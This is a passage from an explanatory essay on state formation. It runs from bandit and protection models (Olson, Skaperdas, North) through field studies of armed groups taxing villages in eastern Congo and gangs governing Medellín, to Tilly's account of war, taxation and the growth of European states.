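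Skaperdas modeled a similar problem in enough detail to show where the gains from protection go. Suppose 100 people live without a government, and each could produce one unit of output by working full time. Each producer divides his time between working and guarding, and the share of his output he keeps equals the share of his time he spends guarding. He does best by splitting his time equally, which lets him produce 0.5 units and keep 0.25. Bandits take the rest. People move between producing and banditry until both yield the same income, which leaves 50 producers, 50 bandits and a total output of 25 units.

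A single ruler then hires 20 guards, enough to end banditry. The other 80 people produce, and output rises to 40. But the producers can keep from the ruler only what they could keep from bandits, so producers and guards still get 0.25 each. The ruler takes the entire gain of 15.

The result is worse if the ruler is better than bandits at seizing output. Producers then spend two thirds of their time guarding against him. In Skaperdas's example, total output falls to 30, and each subject gets about 0.15, roughly 40 percent less than under anarchy. The ruler's income rises only from 15 to about 15.2, but he would still not limit himself to the lower tax rate if he could.

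Skaperdas and Olson reach different results partly because they make different assumptions about trust. Olson assumes that subjects know what the ruler will take and can count on keeping the rest. Skaperdas assumes that subjects cannot enforce a promised tax rate, so they waste time defending themselves against the ruler who protects them. Evidence from armed groups that tax villages today can help show which assumption is closer to the truth.

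Adding more rulers does not help the producers in this model. With four rulers and the most effective fighting technology Skaperdas allowed, half the population are producers, an eighth are guards and three eighths are warriors. Total output falls to 25, the same as under anarchy, and the rulers make no profit. Lane's two lords on one road would have the same problem. Groups of producers who protected themselves would do better in isolation, but Skaperdas found no example in his model where they matched even the standard of living under anarchy once they had to defend themselves against neighboring rulers.

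In Olson's defense, these models show only that a ruler could be worse than anarchy, not that most rulers were. Whether a ruler is an improvement also depends on how bad anarchy is. If roving bandits take nearly everything, almost any regular tax is better, but a ruler has less to offer farmers who can usually hide their grain. The economists Herschel Grossman and Suk Jae Noh, whose work Skaperdas discusses, argued that a ruler who overtaxes is more likely to face a successful revolt. Rulers who last should therefore be fairly moderate, provided their subjects can revolt.

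Rival rulers can also agree to fight less. After decades of warfare in late medieval Genoa, the main clans hired an outsider each year to serve as *podestà*, an official who kept order and did basic administrative work. They limited his power so he could not help one clan defeat the rest. The arrangement seems to have worked for several decades.

### Why a ruler may keep his subjects poor

Douglass North gave another reason a self-interested ruler may govern badly. In *The Historical Evolution of Polities*, he explained that a ruler can raise his income by letting subjects own and accumulate wealth, but wealthier and freer subjects are also better able to overthrow him. He may therefore keep property rules that make everyone poorer.

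Suppose a ruler collects 25 a year under the old rules and has a 5 percent chance of losing power after each year. By the same calculation as for the mill, his expected total is 500. A reform would raise his revenue to 35 a year but increase the risk to 20 percent, which cuts his expected total to 175. He will refuse the reform even though it would increase both his subjects' income and his own revenue in any year he survived.

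A ruler's most dangerous rivals were often people who already had soldiers. Tilly listed tax exemptions, honorific offices and claims on the national treasury among the favors rulers used to win the support of local magnates. Exempting a great lord shifts the tax burden to peasants and merchants, and it may reduce the output of the whole kingdom. But a king may still consider the exemption worthwhile if he would otherwise have to fight that lord.

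Subjects cannot easily solve the problem by offering the ruler a share of the extra wealth, because they fear he will confiscate the rest later and he fears they will use it against him. North's solution was rules that both sides had an interest in keeping. His argument is consistent with Olson's account of a secure ruler, who has no such fears, but it means that Olson's account fits poorly with much of early modern Europe, where many kings had armed rivals at home and abroad.

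Olson also assumed that rulers want as large a surplus as possible. *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objected that real stationary bandits such as Stalin and Mao did not behave like profit maximizers. Olson had anticipated part of this objection. He counted military power, international prestige and larger domains among the things on which autocrats spend their surplus, and he thought that Stalinist regimes had obtained a larger share of output for their own purposes than any others. These aims may explain why such regimes took so much. They do not explain mass executions, which deprived the state of people it could have taxed, so a ruler's interest in output protects his subjects only while it outweighs any motive he has to kill them.

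## Armed groups that tax and protect today

Archives from early modern Europe record what rulers collected, but they seldom show an armed group deciding whether to loot a place or settle there and tax it. Researchers can ask about these decisions where armed groups still collect taxes. *On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2018) reconstructs the histories of villages and mines in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. *Gang rule* (Blattman, Duncan and colleagues, 2024) studies street gangs in Medellín, Colombia. Both manuscripts later appeared in economics journals, in 2020 and 2025 respectively.

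### Taxing what cannot be hidden

The Congolese government has lost direct control of large parts of the east, where 132 armed groups were active in 2017. One of them, the Nduma Defense of Congo-Renouvelé, had 2,377 fighters and administrators that September and taxed 38,480 adults in 108 villages. It had an anthem, took a census, collected a monthly poll tax, sold mining permits, punished theft and ran monopolies on beer, liquor and cigarettes.

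To find out when groups take on this kind of work, Sánchez de la Sierra sent surveyors to 239 villages with 411 mining sites between them. The surveyors spent a week in each village, trained local "history specialists", interviewed randomly chosen households in private and checked the accounts against each other. This produced a yearly record from 1995 to 2013, but people had to remember events up to twenty years old. He considered their estimates of past mineral prices extremely unreliable, so he used US prices, over which Congolese armed groups had little influence.

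He used two price rises as experiments. In 2000, Sony's announcement of the PlayStation 2 set off a rush for coltan, an ore used in making the console. The price rose from $90 to $590 per kilogram, then collapsed at the end of the year. The price of gold rose after 2006 as investors looked for a safe place for their money, and by 2012 gold cost up to six times as much as before.

Coltan is much harder to hide than gold. A miner produces about 20 kilograms a day, and porters carry it out in bags of up to 75 kilograms, so armed men can block the path, inspect the bags and take a share. A gold miner produces only 1 to 10 grams a day, which he can hide or even swallow. When the price of coltan rose, armed groups took control of the coltan mines, taxed the ore as it left and provided security there. They responded to a rise in the price of gold by settling in the villages where miners' families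 spent their earnings, and they sold permits to work in the mines.

A doubling of the coltan price made it about 5 percentage points more likely that one armed group controlled a coltan mine, and about 4 points more likely that a group provided security there. A doubling of the gold price raised the same probabilities in gold villages by about 8 and 10 points. On the study's combined indexes, a doubling had effects of about 0.11 standard deviations at coltan mines and 0.23 in gold villages. The study's text gives these index effects as 0.16 and 0.33 because its estimates are for a one-unit rise in the logarithm of the price. All the figures for a doubling are converted from those estimates, assuming natural logarithms, in which a one-unit rise multiplies the price by about 2.7.

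The effect of coltan was concentrated in mines near airstrips, from which traders flew the ore out. This is good evidence that the groups came for the revenue. They also fought over it. In 2000 the share of coltan municipalities that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points, compared with 25 points in gold municipalities. These groups went to war to get revenue, which reverses the order in Tilly's account, where rulers look for revenue because they are at war. The study therefore supports his link between taxation and protection better than his claim that war builds administrations.

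Whether an armed group set up a tax administration also depended on what it could tax. Taxing a village market takes more organization than running a roadblock, which needs few staff. When gold prices doubled, a group was about 5 percentage points more likely to run a tax administration in a gold-mining village. But a richer source of revenue can also lead a group to govern less. When coltan prices doubled, a group was 3 to 4 percentage points less likely to run a tax administration in a coltan-mining village, apparently because its men were more useful at the mine.

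### Whether the villagers gained

The study counted 615 episodes in which one armed group controlled a village. The groups differed widely in what they took and provided.

| Who controlled the village | Share of episodes | Households that considered it legitimate | Years with a poll tax | Years with security in the village |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External groups, mostly from foreign ethnic groups | 37% | 17% | 80% | 29% |
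| Congolese army units | 26% | 69% | 46% | 72% |
| Regional militias | 19% | 20% | 82% | 28% |
| Village militias | 18% | 75% | 85% | 59% |

External groups and regional militias collected a poll tax in about four years out of five but provided security in the village in fewer than one in three. So in many of the years when villagers paid the tax, they got no protection in return, which is extortion. Soldiers in the army units also collected illegal taxes for themselves and ran protection rackets much like those of the other groups.

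Sánchez de la Sierra measured welfare by households' cattle purchases and the numbers of weddings and people moving in. Welfare was 0.24 standard deviations higher when a militia controlled the village and 0.32 higher when an army unit did, but external groups made no clear difference. This comparison could be misleading if armed groups chose villages that were already becoming richer, so he also used a peace agreement under which the main external group and the regional militias left most of their territory after 2003. By this method, militia control raised welfare by 0.71 standard deviations, and the effect of external control was again too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

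The larger estimate for militias comes mostly from migration. Militias had almost no effect on cattle purchases, and their effect on weddings was not statistically significant. Migrants evidently preferred these villages to wherever they had been living, but during a war the villages may just have been safer, so the migration doesn't show that residents became richer.

He attributed the difference between the groups to their aims, since militias and the army were supposed to serve the population. But the benefits came mainly from regional militias, which only a fifth of households considered legitimate. Village militias had no significant effect, perhaps because they were too weak to protect anyone, so strength may have mattered as much as good intentions. Running a tax administration was not enough to benefit villagers, since external groups had one in 68 percent of the years they controlled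 a village, the same share as regional militias. Olson's view that subjects gain from a stationary bandit therefore holds for only some of these groups.

### When rebels can no longer tax

Olson argued that a bandit who expects to stay will take less. The coltan price shocks cannot test this, because a high price makes a mine more worth keeping but also attracts rivals who may take it. A follow-up study by Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, comes closer to a test. In 2009 the Congolese army drove the FDLR, a mainly Hutu rebel group, out of villages the rebels had been taxing. The rebels survived in the surrounding forest, and the army was too weak to guard the villages.

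The rebels began to pillage the people they had previously taxed. In each targeted village, kidnappings rose by 24 percentage points a year, rape by 18 and plundering by 10, and the attacks continued for four to five years. A villager explained that armed men who don't control a place for long prefer to pillage because "there is nothing for them to save". The rebels avoided villages where soldiers were stationed and used informants to find out where the wealth was, which fits pillage better than revenge or an attempt at reconquest. Rebel groups that the army had not targeted did not become more violent.

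The villagers had therefore paid taxes partly so that the tax collector would not rob them, like the first part of the payment for a Russian *krysha*. By Tilly's definition, this makes the FDLR a racketeer. Yet breaking up the racket left its victims worse off for years, which is broadly consistent with Schelling's argument about organized crime. Their yearly taxes did fall, from $17,902 to $10,620 per village, but they now paid them informally to state officers.

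The earlier peace agreement had also extended the state's control and increased its tax revenue, without a similar rise in violence. But Henn and colleagues found that rebels had learned the government would reward them for making peace, and that new armed groups, mutinies and rival chains of command inside the army followed.

### How gangs sell order in Medellín

Medellín has a professional city government, plenty of tax revenue and about as many police officers per head as Los Angeles. It also has around 350 gangs, known as *combos*, and nearly every low- or middle-income neighborhood has one. A typical combo has 15 to 40 salaried members and a local monopoly on retail drug sales, which are usually its most profitable business by far. Blattman and colleagues interviewed 140 members of 79 criminal groups, about half of them in prison, and surveyed nearly 7,000 residents and businesses in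 2019.

Combos stop street fights, punish thieves, collect debts and settle quarrels between neighbors. One community leader described fines of 100,000 to 500,000 pesos for fighting, regardless of who started it. In 31 percent of neighborhoods, residents said that the combo responded to disputes and disorder more often than the state did. Combos were also easier to reach than city officials, whose offices close in the evenings and on holidays. But combos can be openly partial, and some enforce contracts in favor of whoever hired them.

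Many combos charge a weekly security fee, which residents call a *vacuna*, or vaccine. The median fee is about $1 for households that pay it and $2 for businesses. Businesses pay about 3 percent of their profits in these fees, compared with 6 percent in municipal taxes. Twenty-seven percent of businesses thought the fee was too high, while 54 percent thought their municipal taxes were. About half the respondents expected threats or assaults if they refused to pay. The rest thought the combo would just stop protecting them, as a legitimate protector would. Bus lines and delivery drivers from outside the neighborhood pay heavy fees and seldom get anything in return.

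### Why gangs governed more near the state

If gangs fill a gap left by the state, they should govern less where the state is closer. Blattman and colleagues tested this using a change in Medellín's internal borders. In 1987 the city divided its six districts into sixteen, each with its own police station and offices for settling disputes. Two blocks a short walk apart could then belong to different districts, with one much farther from its district headquarters than the other. The city also expanded its security services, from 1.4 police officers per 1,000 residents in 1983 to 3.6 in 2017.

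The researchers compared pairs of blocks within 300 meters of the new borders. Residents on both sides could use the same schools and clinics, so a lasting difference between the blocks should come from their distance to the police and dispute offices. The median difference in that distance was about 400 meters. On blocks that much closer to the offices, gang governance was about 24 percent higher and residents rated the gang about 18 percent more accessible. State services were also about 11 percent higher, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

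Several gang leaders had already offered an explanation. They said they kept order mainly because fights and robberies bring in police, who scare away customers and seize drugs. In a simplified version of the researchers' model, the change in a gang's services for each extra unit of state services is

(λπ − γ) / 2β

π is the gang's profit from drugs and other business, and λ measures how much more of that profit the gang saves by governing as the state's presence grows. γ measures how readily residents use the state's services instead of the gang's, and β measures how quickly the gang's price falls as it supplies more services. If β is 1, γ is 0.5 and λ is 0.1, a gang with a profit of 2 cuts its services by 0.15 when the state adds one unit, while a gang with a profit of 10 increases them by 0.25.

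The survey partly supports this. Gangs responded most strongly near places that were likely to become profitable drug markets, and hardly responded in places far from them. But the gangs' accessibility did not follow this pattern. Some leaders had also said that governing made residents loyal, but the researchers found no evidence of that. In areas with high drug profits, residents on blocks closer to the state had a lower opinion of both the gang and the state.

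No block-level records of gangs exist from before 1987, so the researchers had to assume that the city did not draw its borders around gang territories. The assumption is reasonable, because the paired blocks did not differ significantly on fifteen of the seventeen other characteristics the researchers checked, and gangs seem to have started governing only in the 2000s. The result concerns a slow, large expansion of the state. In a separate two-year experiment, more attention from civilian officials had no effect on governance on average, and gangs did not seem to react.

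Tilly's price test would mislead an observer in Medellín. Gangs' fees there are low partly because the gangs earn most of their money from drugs and want quiet streets to sell them in. Blattman and colleagues warned that legalizing drugs or treating addicts could therefore make gangs more abusive. They pointed to El Salvador, which has almost no retail drug trade and where gangs have extorted residents while providing little or no order. A comparison of two countries is only suggestive, but it fits what happened in Congo when the FDLR lost its tax revenue.

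### How far these groups resemble early states

The Medellín gangs' reasons for governing depend on an existing state, which bans the drugs they sell and sends the police they want to keep away. Lessing's *Conceptualizing Criminal Governance* (2020) makes a similar point about gang rule in general, noting that residents may still pay taxes to the state, vote and inform on gangs that abuse them. Medellín can therefore show why a protector might provide real order for selfish reasons, but it is weak evidence about how the first states arose.

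Eastern Congo is closer to Tilly's Europe, with many armed groups competing for land and revenue, but they operate within an existing state. The Nduma group set its business tax to compete with the Congolese state's rate and used tax tokens like those of the Belgian colonial government. Many of the other protectors were soldiers of the national army. Tilly's European rulers could conquer and absorb their neighbors, but Henn and colleagues noted that civil wars in Africa since independence have, with rare exceptions, ended with the existing state regaining its territory. Neither study observed a small protector growing into a national state, though eighteen years of village histories is a short time in which to see that happen.

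In a larger and more recent case, the rebel movement AFC/M23 took the Congolese city of Goma in January 2025 and has since built up an administration, security forces, taxes and public services. The University of Bayreuth's *New study sheds light on a de facto state* (2026) describes research on how the movement governs the city. Global Voices' *In the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, mining revenue is helping* (2025) cites a United Nations estimate that the M23 made about $800,000 a month from taxing coltan. According to allAfrica, the movement also charges foreign visitors working with aid groups between $50 and $500 for a visa, so those traveling from the capital to Goma need two visas.

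Afrique XXI's *DRC: The M23 occupation, one year on* reports excessive taxation, little accountability and weak popular support. This is roughly what Sánchez de la Sierra's results for external groups would predict, though nobody has yet measured the effect on welfare in Goma. The M23's close ties with Rwanda also make it hard to tell how much its government depends on taxation and how much on foreign help.

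## How war, taxation and the removal of rivals built the state

In his 1985 essay, Tilly gave an account of how some European protectors grew into national states. He began by separating four uses of force that Lane had treated as one.

### Four uses of force

War making means eliminating or neutralizing the ruler's own rivals outside his territory. State making, in Tilly's narrow sense, means doing the same to his rivals inside it. Protection means doing so to the enemies of the ruler's clients. Extraction means acquiring the resources for the other three activities, by methods ranging from plunder to regular tribute to bureaucratic taxation. These activities can overlap. For example, a naval war against foreign merchants may weaken a rival king and also protect their competitors at home.

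Each activity left a different kind of organization behind, and some conditions made it more expensive.

| Activity | What it left behind | What raised its cost | Tilly's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| War making | Armies, navies and supply services | A large army raised from a small population | Brandenburg-Prussia, where the cost was high |
| State making | Police and lasting means of surveillance | Great landlords or distinct religious groups | Sweden, where the cost was low |
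| Protection | Courts and representative assemblies | A wide area to protect | Portugal, which tried to keep rivals out of the spice trade |
| Extraction | Tax offices and accounting | A small economy with little trade | England, where the cost was low |

Tilly lists courts and assemblies under protection because the state's clients used them to demand protection. The police also had a political purpose. Governments kept them separate from the army and under government control, which made the police less useful to a magnate planning a revolt.

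### How one war paid for the next

In Tilly's idealized sequence, a great lord fights well enough to dominate a large territory. To keep fighting, he needs men, weapons, food, lodging and transport, or the money to buy them, and he takes these from the people who live there. This brings him into conflict with local lords who already take from the same people.

Suppose a valley can pay 20 a year, but the baron who holds its castle keeps 12 and passes 8 to the king. A siege would cost the king 30. If it succeeded, he would collect the other 12 every year, for a net gain of 90 over ten years. He could instead offer the baron a pension of 5 a year to dismiss his soldiers and let royal officials collect the tax. The king would then gain 7 a year, or 70 over ten years, with no fighting. The siege is better if he is sure to win. If he has an even chance, its expected gain falls to 30 and he should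 pay the pension. Real kings used both methods, depending on the opportunity. A lord who received a pension also had a reason to defend the government that paid him.

With the baron gone, the king needs officials to assess the valley's harvest and keep accounts, and a court to deal with people who refuse to pay. These officials stay on after the war and make it easier to raise money for the next one. A standing army raised to fight foreigners can also deter rebels at home. The king has made allies of the people who lent him money or helped him control the rest of the population, and he owes them protection in return.

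Taxation could even enlarge the economy it drew on. Jan de Vries, an economic historian whom Tilly quoted, thought that central taxes did as much as any other economic force to push peasants into producing for the market. Taxes raised in wartime seldom fell back to their earlier level, which the economists Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman called a "displacement effect". One likely reason is that the ruler still had to pay interest on his war debts.

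The loop depended on rulers spending more and more on war. The economic historian Richard Bean attributed the increase to technology, arguing that better cannon made small forts vulnerable in the fifteenth century and so gave the advantage to large armies and centralized governments. Tilly replied that Bean had the dates wrong, since artillery sieges of fortified cities became the normal way of fighting only in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Builders also soon designed fortifications to resist the guns. Tilly agreed that cannon favored states with more taxable wealth, but mainly because the new fortifications were expensive.

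### France from 1522 to 1715

In 1522, after losing Milan, Francis I raised a loan that was the first of the *rentes sur l'Hôtel de Ville*, bonds that the city government of Paris administered and the crown backed with revenue from the capital. By 1595 the national debt had reached 300 million francs. When Louis XIV died in 1715, it was about 3 billion, or roughly eighteen years of royal revenue. At 5 percent interest, a debt that large would cost the crown 90 percent of its income every year.

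These figures exaggerate the growth of the debt somewhat, because prices rose and the crown manipulated the currency. The crown also went bankrupt several times, which should have reduced the debt. Tilly attributed the increase to borrowing for war. The great financiers who lent the king money often also held contracts to collect his taxes.

Royal power grew unevenly. After 1550 the Wars of Religion interrupted the foreign expansion that Francis had begun, and the crown resumed it in earnest only in the 1620s. In that decade Louis XIII and his chief minister, Cardinal Richelieu, destroyed the castles of great rebel lords, both Protestant and Catholic. The king also began to condemn dueling, the carrying of lethal weapons and private armies. By the end of the decade Richelieu was declaring a royal monopoly of force as doctrine, but the crown took another half-century to achieve it.

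France openly entered the Thirty Years' War in 1635, and the crown's credit weakened as the cost of the war rose. To collect taxes, the crown sent intendants, commissioners who answered directly to the king, into the provinces, bypassing local officials if necessary. The need for war money produced the kind of administration that Tilly's account predicts, but it also made enemies for the crown. During the Fronde, a series of revolts between 1648 and 1653, great nobles again assembled armies. The Parisian bourgeoisie also turned against the government, partly because it had failed to pay its *rentes* (government annuities).

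The regencies of child kings give a rough measure of how far the crown had disarmed its rivals. Earlier regencies had reliably produced civil wars, and the Fronde broke out during one of these regencies. The next regency began in 1715, when Louis XIV died and left a five-year-old heir and an enormous debt, but no lord raised an army.

However, the state that Louis XIV left was still partly in private hands. The international relations scholar Benno Teschke (1999), in *The Making of the Westphalian State-System*, pointed out that kings short of money sold public offices, and that nobles bought regiments and recruited and maintained the soldiers themselves. Selling an office was much like borrowing, because the king got cash immediately but gave up future income and some of his control over the official. War could therefore disperse authority as well as concentrate it.

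The blog Duck of Minerva argues that Tilly's account would fail if war mainly weakened central government in Western Europe around 1600, and considers evidence of this the most dangerous kind for him. It credits recent military and fiscal historians with showing that war did have this effect. They found that mercenary companies and private entrepreneurs ran most warfare until the late seventeenth century.

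That finding counts against any claim that war quickly gave kings armies of their own. It weakens the link between war and taxation less, because a king who hired a private army still had to raise the money to pay it. Tilly himself wrote that most of Europe did not have permanent professional armies under royal control until the later eighteenth century. But if such armies took 250 years of war to produce, something besides war must help explain why they appeared when they did.

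### Why costlier activities left larger organizations

Tilly proposed that, other things being equal, the more an activity cost a ruler, the larger the government organization it left behind. The cost depended on what the ruler was trying to do and how easily he could get the resources.

Suppose two kings each need 100 for an army after paying their tax collectors. The first taxes trade at a busy port, where collection uses up 5 percent of the revenue, so he has to raise about 105. The second has to send men to every farm, which uses up 25 percent, so he has to raise about 133. The second king therefore spends more than six times as much on collection to pay for the same army.

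Brandenburg-Prussia had a small population, and its effort to match the armies of much larger neighbors created an immense structure that, in Tilly's words, "militarized and bureaucratized much of German social life". England had a larger and more commercial economy to tax, so it needed only a relatively small fiscal apparatus. Britain also depended less on expensive land forces than its Continental rivals and drew more of its revenue from customs and excise, which were cheaper to collect than taxes on land. Holland combined high taxes with a surprisingly small tax administration.

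A large bureaucracy can therefore be a sign that a government finds it hard to raise money, so the number of officials is a poor measure of a state's power. Failed efforts could also enlarge a state. Portugal failed to shut its competitors out of the spice trade, but the attempt still built up a massive state structure.

The rule is harder to apply to countries where several activities were expensive at once. Tilly attributed Spain's swollen royal court and law courts to centuries of subduing internal enemies, which is state making. Two pages later, Spain is perhaps his best example of a country that made war with relatively little state making, so its military became unusually independent in politics. Each description might be true of a different period, but he did not say which periods he meant. Without separate measures of each activity, it is too easy to infer the activity from the organization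 a country ended up with.

### A state that nobody designed

In Tilly's account, rulers took each step in the loop for an immediate reason, and the national state was a by-product that they did not need to plan. A king hired tax collectors because he had soldiers to pay, and demolished a castle because its owner had rebelled.

Evidence that rulers built lasting administrations in peacetime, for purposes unrelated to their rivals, would count against Tilly's account. England's early Exchequer and royal courts may be examples. The evidence from taxation is more mixed. Until the sixteenth century the English expected their kings to live off royal property and to levy taxes only for war. In 1534 Henry VIII's minister Thomas Cromwell drafted a tax bill that justified the levy on other grounds. Tilly acknowledged this but maintained that war remained the main cause of rising taxes and debt.

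Evidence of deliberate design would also count against Tilly, and Richelieu's doctrine is a difficult case for him. Richelieu announced a royal monopoly of force and then spent years enforcing it, so the monopoly is unlikely to have been an accident. The by-product thesis survives only in a narrower form, in which Richelieu meant to disarm the king's rivals but did not intend the whole apparatus of courts, police and tax offices that eventually grew up around the crown.

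The thesis that rulers built states without intending to fits the first national states better than their imitators, because later rulers had existing states to copy. Tilly quoted the political scientist George Modelski, who observed that Peter the Great rebuilt Russia on Dutch precepts and examples. Peter may have wanted a stronger state only to fight his neighbors, but he did intend to build one.

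A ruler can want both victory and good administration, so his choices when he cannot have both are better evidence of his priorities than his stated aims. French kings who sold offices to pay for a campaign gave up control of their government for an advantage in war. The sale of offices therefore counts against the claim that war centralized the state, but it supports Tilly's account of what kings cared about most.

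### Is the theory circular?

If every ruler built an army because his neighbors threatened him, someone must have made the first threat. Teschke objected that Tilly and others who explain states by military competition could not say who made it or why. States that share a border do not have to fight. He thought these scholars either assumed that people naturally seek as much power as possible or treated competition between states as a fact of nature. According to a review of *Does War Make States?*, his 2017 chapter in that volume, *After the Tilly Thesis*, again argues that Tilly has no explanation of warfare and that this makes his argument about war and states circular.

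Teschke's own explanation starts with property. Before capitalism, ruling classes lived on what they could force peasants to hand over. A capitalist can raise profits by investing in better methods, but a lord gained mainly by taking more from his peasants or by seizing land and people from other lords. War was therefore an economic necessity for the ruling class, and the state system grew out of the struggle over land and labor.

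Part of the charge is too strong. A loop in which war enlarges the state and a larger state fights bigger wars is not circular reasoning, because each step happens after the one before. The loop does need a starting point, which Tilly found in a power holder's effort to monopolize violence in the territory next to his base. Tilly also asked "Why war?" His answer, which is close to Teschke's, was that a local lord who enlarged the area under his control collected more tribute, and that kings followed the same logic on a larger scale.

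But Teschke is right that Tilly's 1985 essay leaves a gap, because it doesn't explain why conquest was a better way to get rich than improving the land a ruler already had, which Tilly's reply assumes. Teschke's theory of property explains this. Skaperdas gives a different explanation, that a conqueror collects revenue for years from the land he wins. Tilly could accept either one without changing the rest of his loop.

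One could also reply that a theory need not explain its own starting point, just as doctors can show that smoking causes cancer without knowing why people smoke. This reply works only if nothing else causes both war and the growth of the state. Suppose a king rules rich towns whose merchants trust his courts. He can borrow more and fight longer, and he would probably have more officials than his neighbors even in peacetime. Someone who compared him with a poorer king would find that the king who fought more also had the larger state, although the towns and courts had produced much of both.

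Hui reports in *How Tilly's State Formation Paradigm is Revolutionizing the Study of Chinese Statemaking* that the political scientist Hendrik Spruyt considers the ability to wage war an intervening variable that itself needs explaining. This objection is more damaging than the charge of circularity because it gives a reason to doubt the size of war's effect even where war and state building clearly went together.

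Teschke also argued that similar military pressure produced very different states. During the Hundred Years War, England held its own against a France with three times its population, and the Dutch later resisted both Spain and France despite having far fewer people than either. Tilly's rule about costs partly explains this, since a small commercial country could be easier to tax than a large agricultural one. But it does not explain why England was already so effective in the fourteenth century, when its economy was overwhelmingly agricultural.

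### Religion, law and ideas

Tilly's rulers resemble businessmen who calculate what a territory will bring in. Philip Gorski and Swaroop Sharma object in *Beyond the Tilly Thesis* that this reads later conditions back into medieval and early modern Europe. They argue that the core of Latin Christendom had dynastic states, rulers who treated their realms as family property, and limited wars, not the sovereign states, predatory rulers and total wars found in theories of this kind.

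Laws of succession and marriage helped decide which territories ended up under one ruler, and a theory based only on armies and revenue would leave this out. The emperor Charles V inherited Spain, the Netherlands and the Austrian lands. Francis I claimed Milan through his great-grandmother, Valentina Visconti, so even the war behind the 1522 loan was partly a dispute over an inheritance.

Tilly's defenders can reply that rulers who inherited claims still needed soldiers to enforce them. Teschke quotes the historian Martin Körner to this effect. Körner described hereditary right and marriage policy as the normal means of acquiring territory, and armed force as usually the last resort when a succession was disputed. Francis, for example, lost Milan despite having a respectable claim to it.

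Tilly also gave law and recognition some role. He borrowed the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe's idea that an authority is legitimate if other authorities are likely to back its decisions. He also noted that from 1648, if not before, the effective states of Europe met at the end of major wars to bargain over boundaries and rulers. Recognition by other powers affected which states survived, though in his account it usually went to those that already had substantial force.

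Religion is harder to fit into Tilly's account. He treated religious divisions mainly as an obstacle to rulers, because a territory with distinct religious groups was harder to subdue. That explains why the Wars of Religion were a problem for the French crown, but not why French people fought one another over doctrine for more than three decades, or why many of them thought a king's faith affected his right to rule. Beliefs could also influence the offices that rulers built, some of which they may have copied from the Church. The theory is most convincing on why governments needed so much money, and weaker on why people considered some rulers' demands for it lawful and others criminal.

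## Coercion, capital and three paths to the national state

Tilly's 1985 rule about costs covered only how much rulers had to spend and how hard the money was to collect. In his 1990 book, he also asked who held the resources rulers needed. A king in a country of grain fields and armed landlords had to make different bargains from a council in a city of bankers.

### Accumulation and concentration

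Coercion and capital each vary in accumulation, which is how much of the resource a territory contains, and in concentration, which is how much of that a few people or places hold. Suppose two provinces each have 10,000 armed men, but a duke commands 9,000 of them in one, while a hundred lords command a hundred each in the other. Both provinces have the same accumulation of coercion, but only the duke can collect a tax everywhere in his province without asking permission. Tilly's own example of plentiful but scattered coercion was a population of armed frontiersmen.

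Capital also varies in how much accumulates and how concentrated it is. Tilly thought that towns grew as capital accumulated, and that its concentration determined whether a region had one big center or many small ones. A region with 300,000 townspeople, for example, may have one great port or thirty towns of 10,000. A ruler with one port can tax its harbor and borrow from its richest families, but those families can also refuse him together.

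Tilly used these properties to explain three broad kinds of state. Rulers who concentrated coercion but had little capital tended to build tribute-taking empires, which had large armies and systems for collecting taxes, while regional magnates still ran local affairs. Where capital was plentiful and many towns had their own soldiers, sovereignty stayed fragmented among city-states and urban leagues, which formed coalitions for a war but built little lasting government above the towns. National states grew where both coercion and capital became concentrated in the same territory.

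Part of this is nearly true by definition, because Tilly's definition of a state already includes concentrated coercion. The claims about capital, and about what rulers had to give up to get control of either resource, are more informative.

### Russia, the Dutch Republic, England and France

Tilly called the route through farming regions with few cities the coercion-intensive path. In Russia, landlords and the tsar's followers held most of the men, horses and grain that an army needed. After annexing the trading city of Novgorod in 1478, Ivan III confiscated the estates of its great landowners and granted land to cavalrymen who agreed to serve him. Land was of little use to them without labor, so later tsars also gave landlords power over the peasants. The law code of 1649 let landlords recover runaway peasants no matter how long ago they had left. Peter the Great later conscripted peasants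 for life, tied noblemen's rank to state service and imposed a poll tax on most of the male population. The resulting state was massive and seldom had to negotiate with bankers, but it relied on serf owners to control the countryside.

The capital-intensive path ran through regions with many commercial cities. In the Dutch Republic, merchants and the town councils they dominated held most of the wealth, and the state had hardly any ruler in the usual sense. The seven provinces sent delegates to the States General, an assembly that needed every province's consent for war, peace and new taxes. Holland alone paid more than half of the common budget. The States General offered merchants protection for their trade and let some of them organize the violence themselves. In 1602 it chartered the East India Company, which could hire soldiers, build forts and sign treaties in Asia. The Republic fought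 great powers for generations, often with foreign troops, but still had only a small central government. Genoa gave its capitalists even more power. From 1407 the city's creditors, organized as the Bank of Saint George, collected many of its taxes themselves.

On the intermediate path, which Tilly called capitalized coercion, the holders of capital and of coercion dealt with each other on fairly equal terms, and rulers drew capitalists into the state itself. In England, commercial landowners and merchants sat in the House of Commons. The government offered them naval protection for their trade and a say over taxes, and the Navigation Act of 1651 reserved imports from Asia, Africa and America for English ships. In return, the government received customs, excise and, later, very large loans. French kings dealt with wealthy men more privately, by selling them bonds, offices and contracts to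 collect taxes. Both countries developed a central administration that could tax and recruit across a large territory.

Tilly described the paths more as contrasting "conditions of life" than as strategies. Rulers everywhere wanted to prepare successfully for war. A tsar could not simply decide to borrow as Amsterdam did, because Russia had few lenders, and Amsterdam's council could not conscript serfs because it had none. If Tilly is right, a ruler who copied another country's tax office without having its merchants or landlords would get different results.

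### Why the middle path won wars

Tilly divided the millennium into four periods according to how rulers got soldiers and money. The dates are approximate and vary between regions.

| Period | Dates | Who fought | How rulers paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrimonialism | Until the 1400s | Feudal levies, town militias and tribes | Tribute and rent from land under their direct control |
| Brokerage | 1400–1700 | Mercenaries hired through contractors | Loans and tax collection by independent capitalists |
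| Nationalization | 1700–1850 | Mass forces drawn increasingly from the state's own people | Taxes collected by the state's own officials |
| Specialization | Since about 1850 | Professional armed forces, separate from the police | Taxes and military budgets under the influence of parliaments |

In the last period, states also took on a much wider range of work unrelated to war, such as regulating industry and supporting the poor.

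During the period of brokerage, a small territory was not much of a handicap, because a rich city could hire the same soldiers a king could. Even armies with a national reputation were mostly foreign. According to the historian Michael Martoccio, only 3,000 of the 85,000 men in Sweden's army in 1633 were Swedes.

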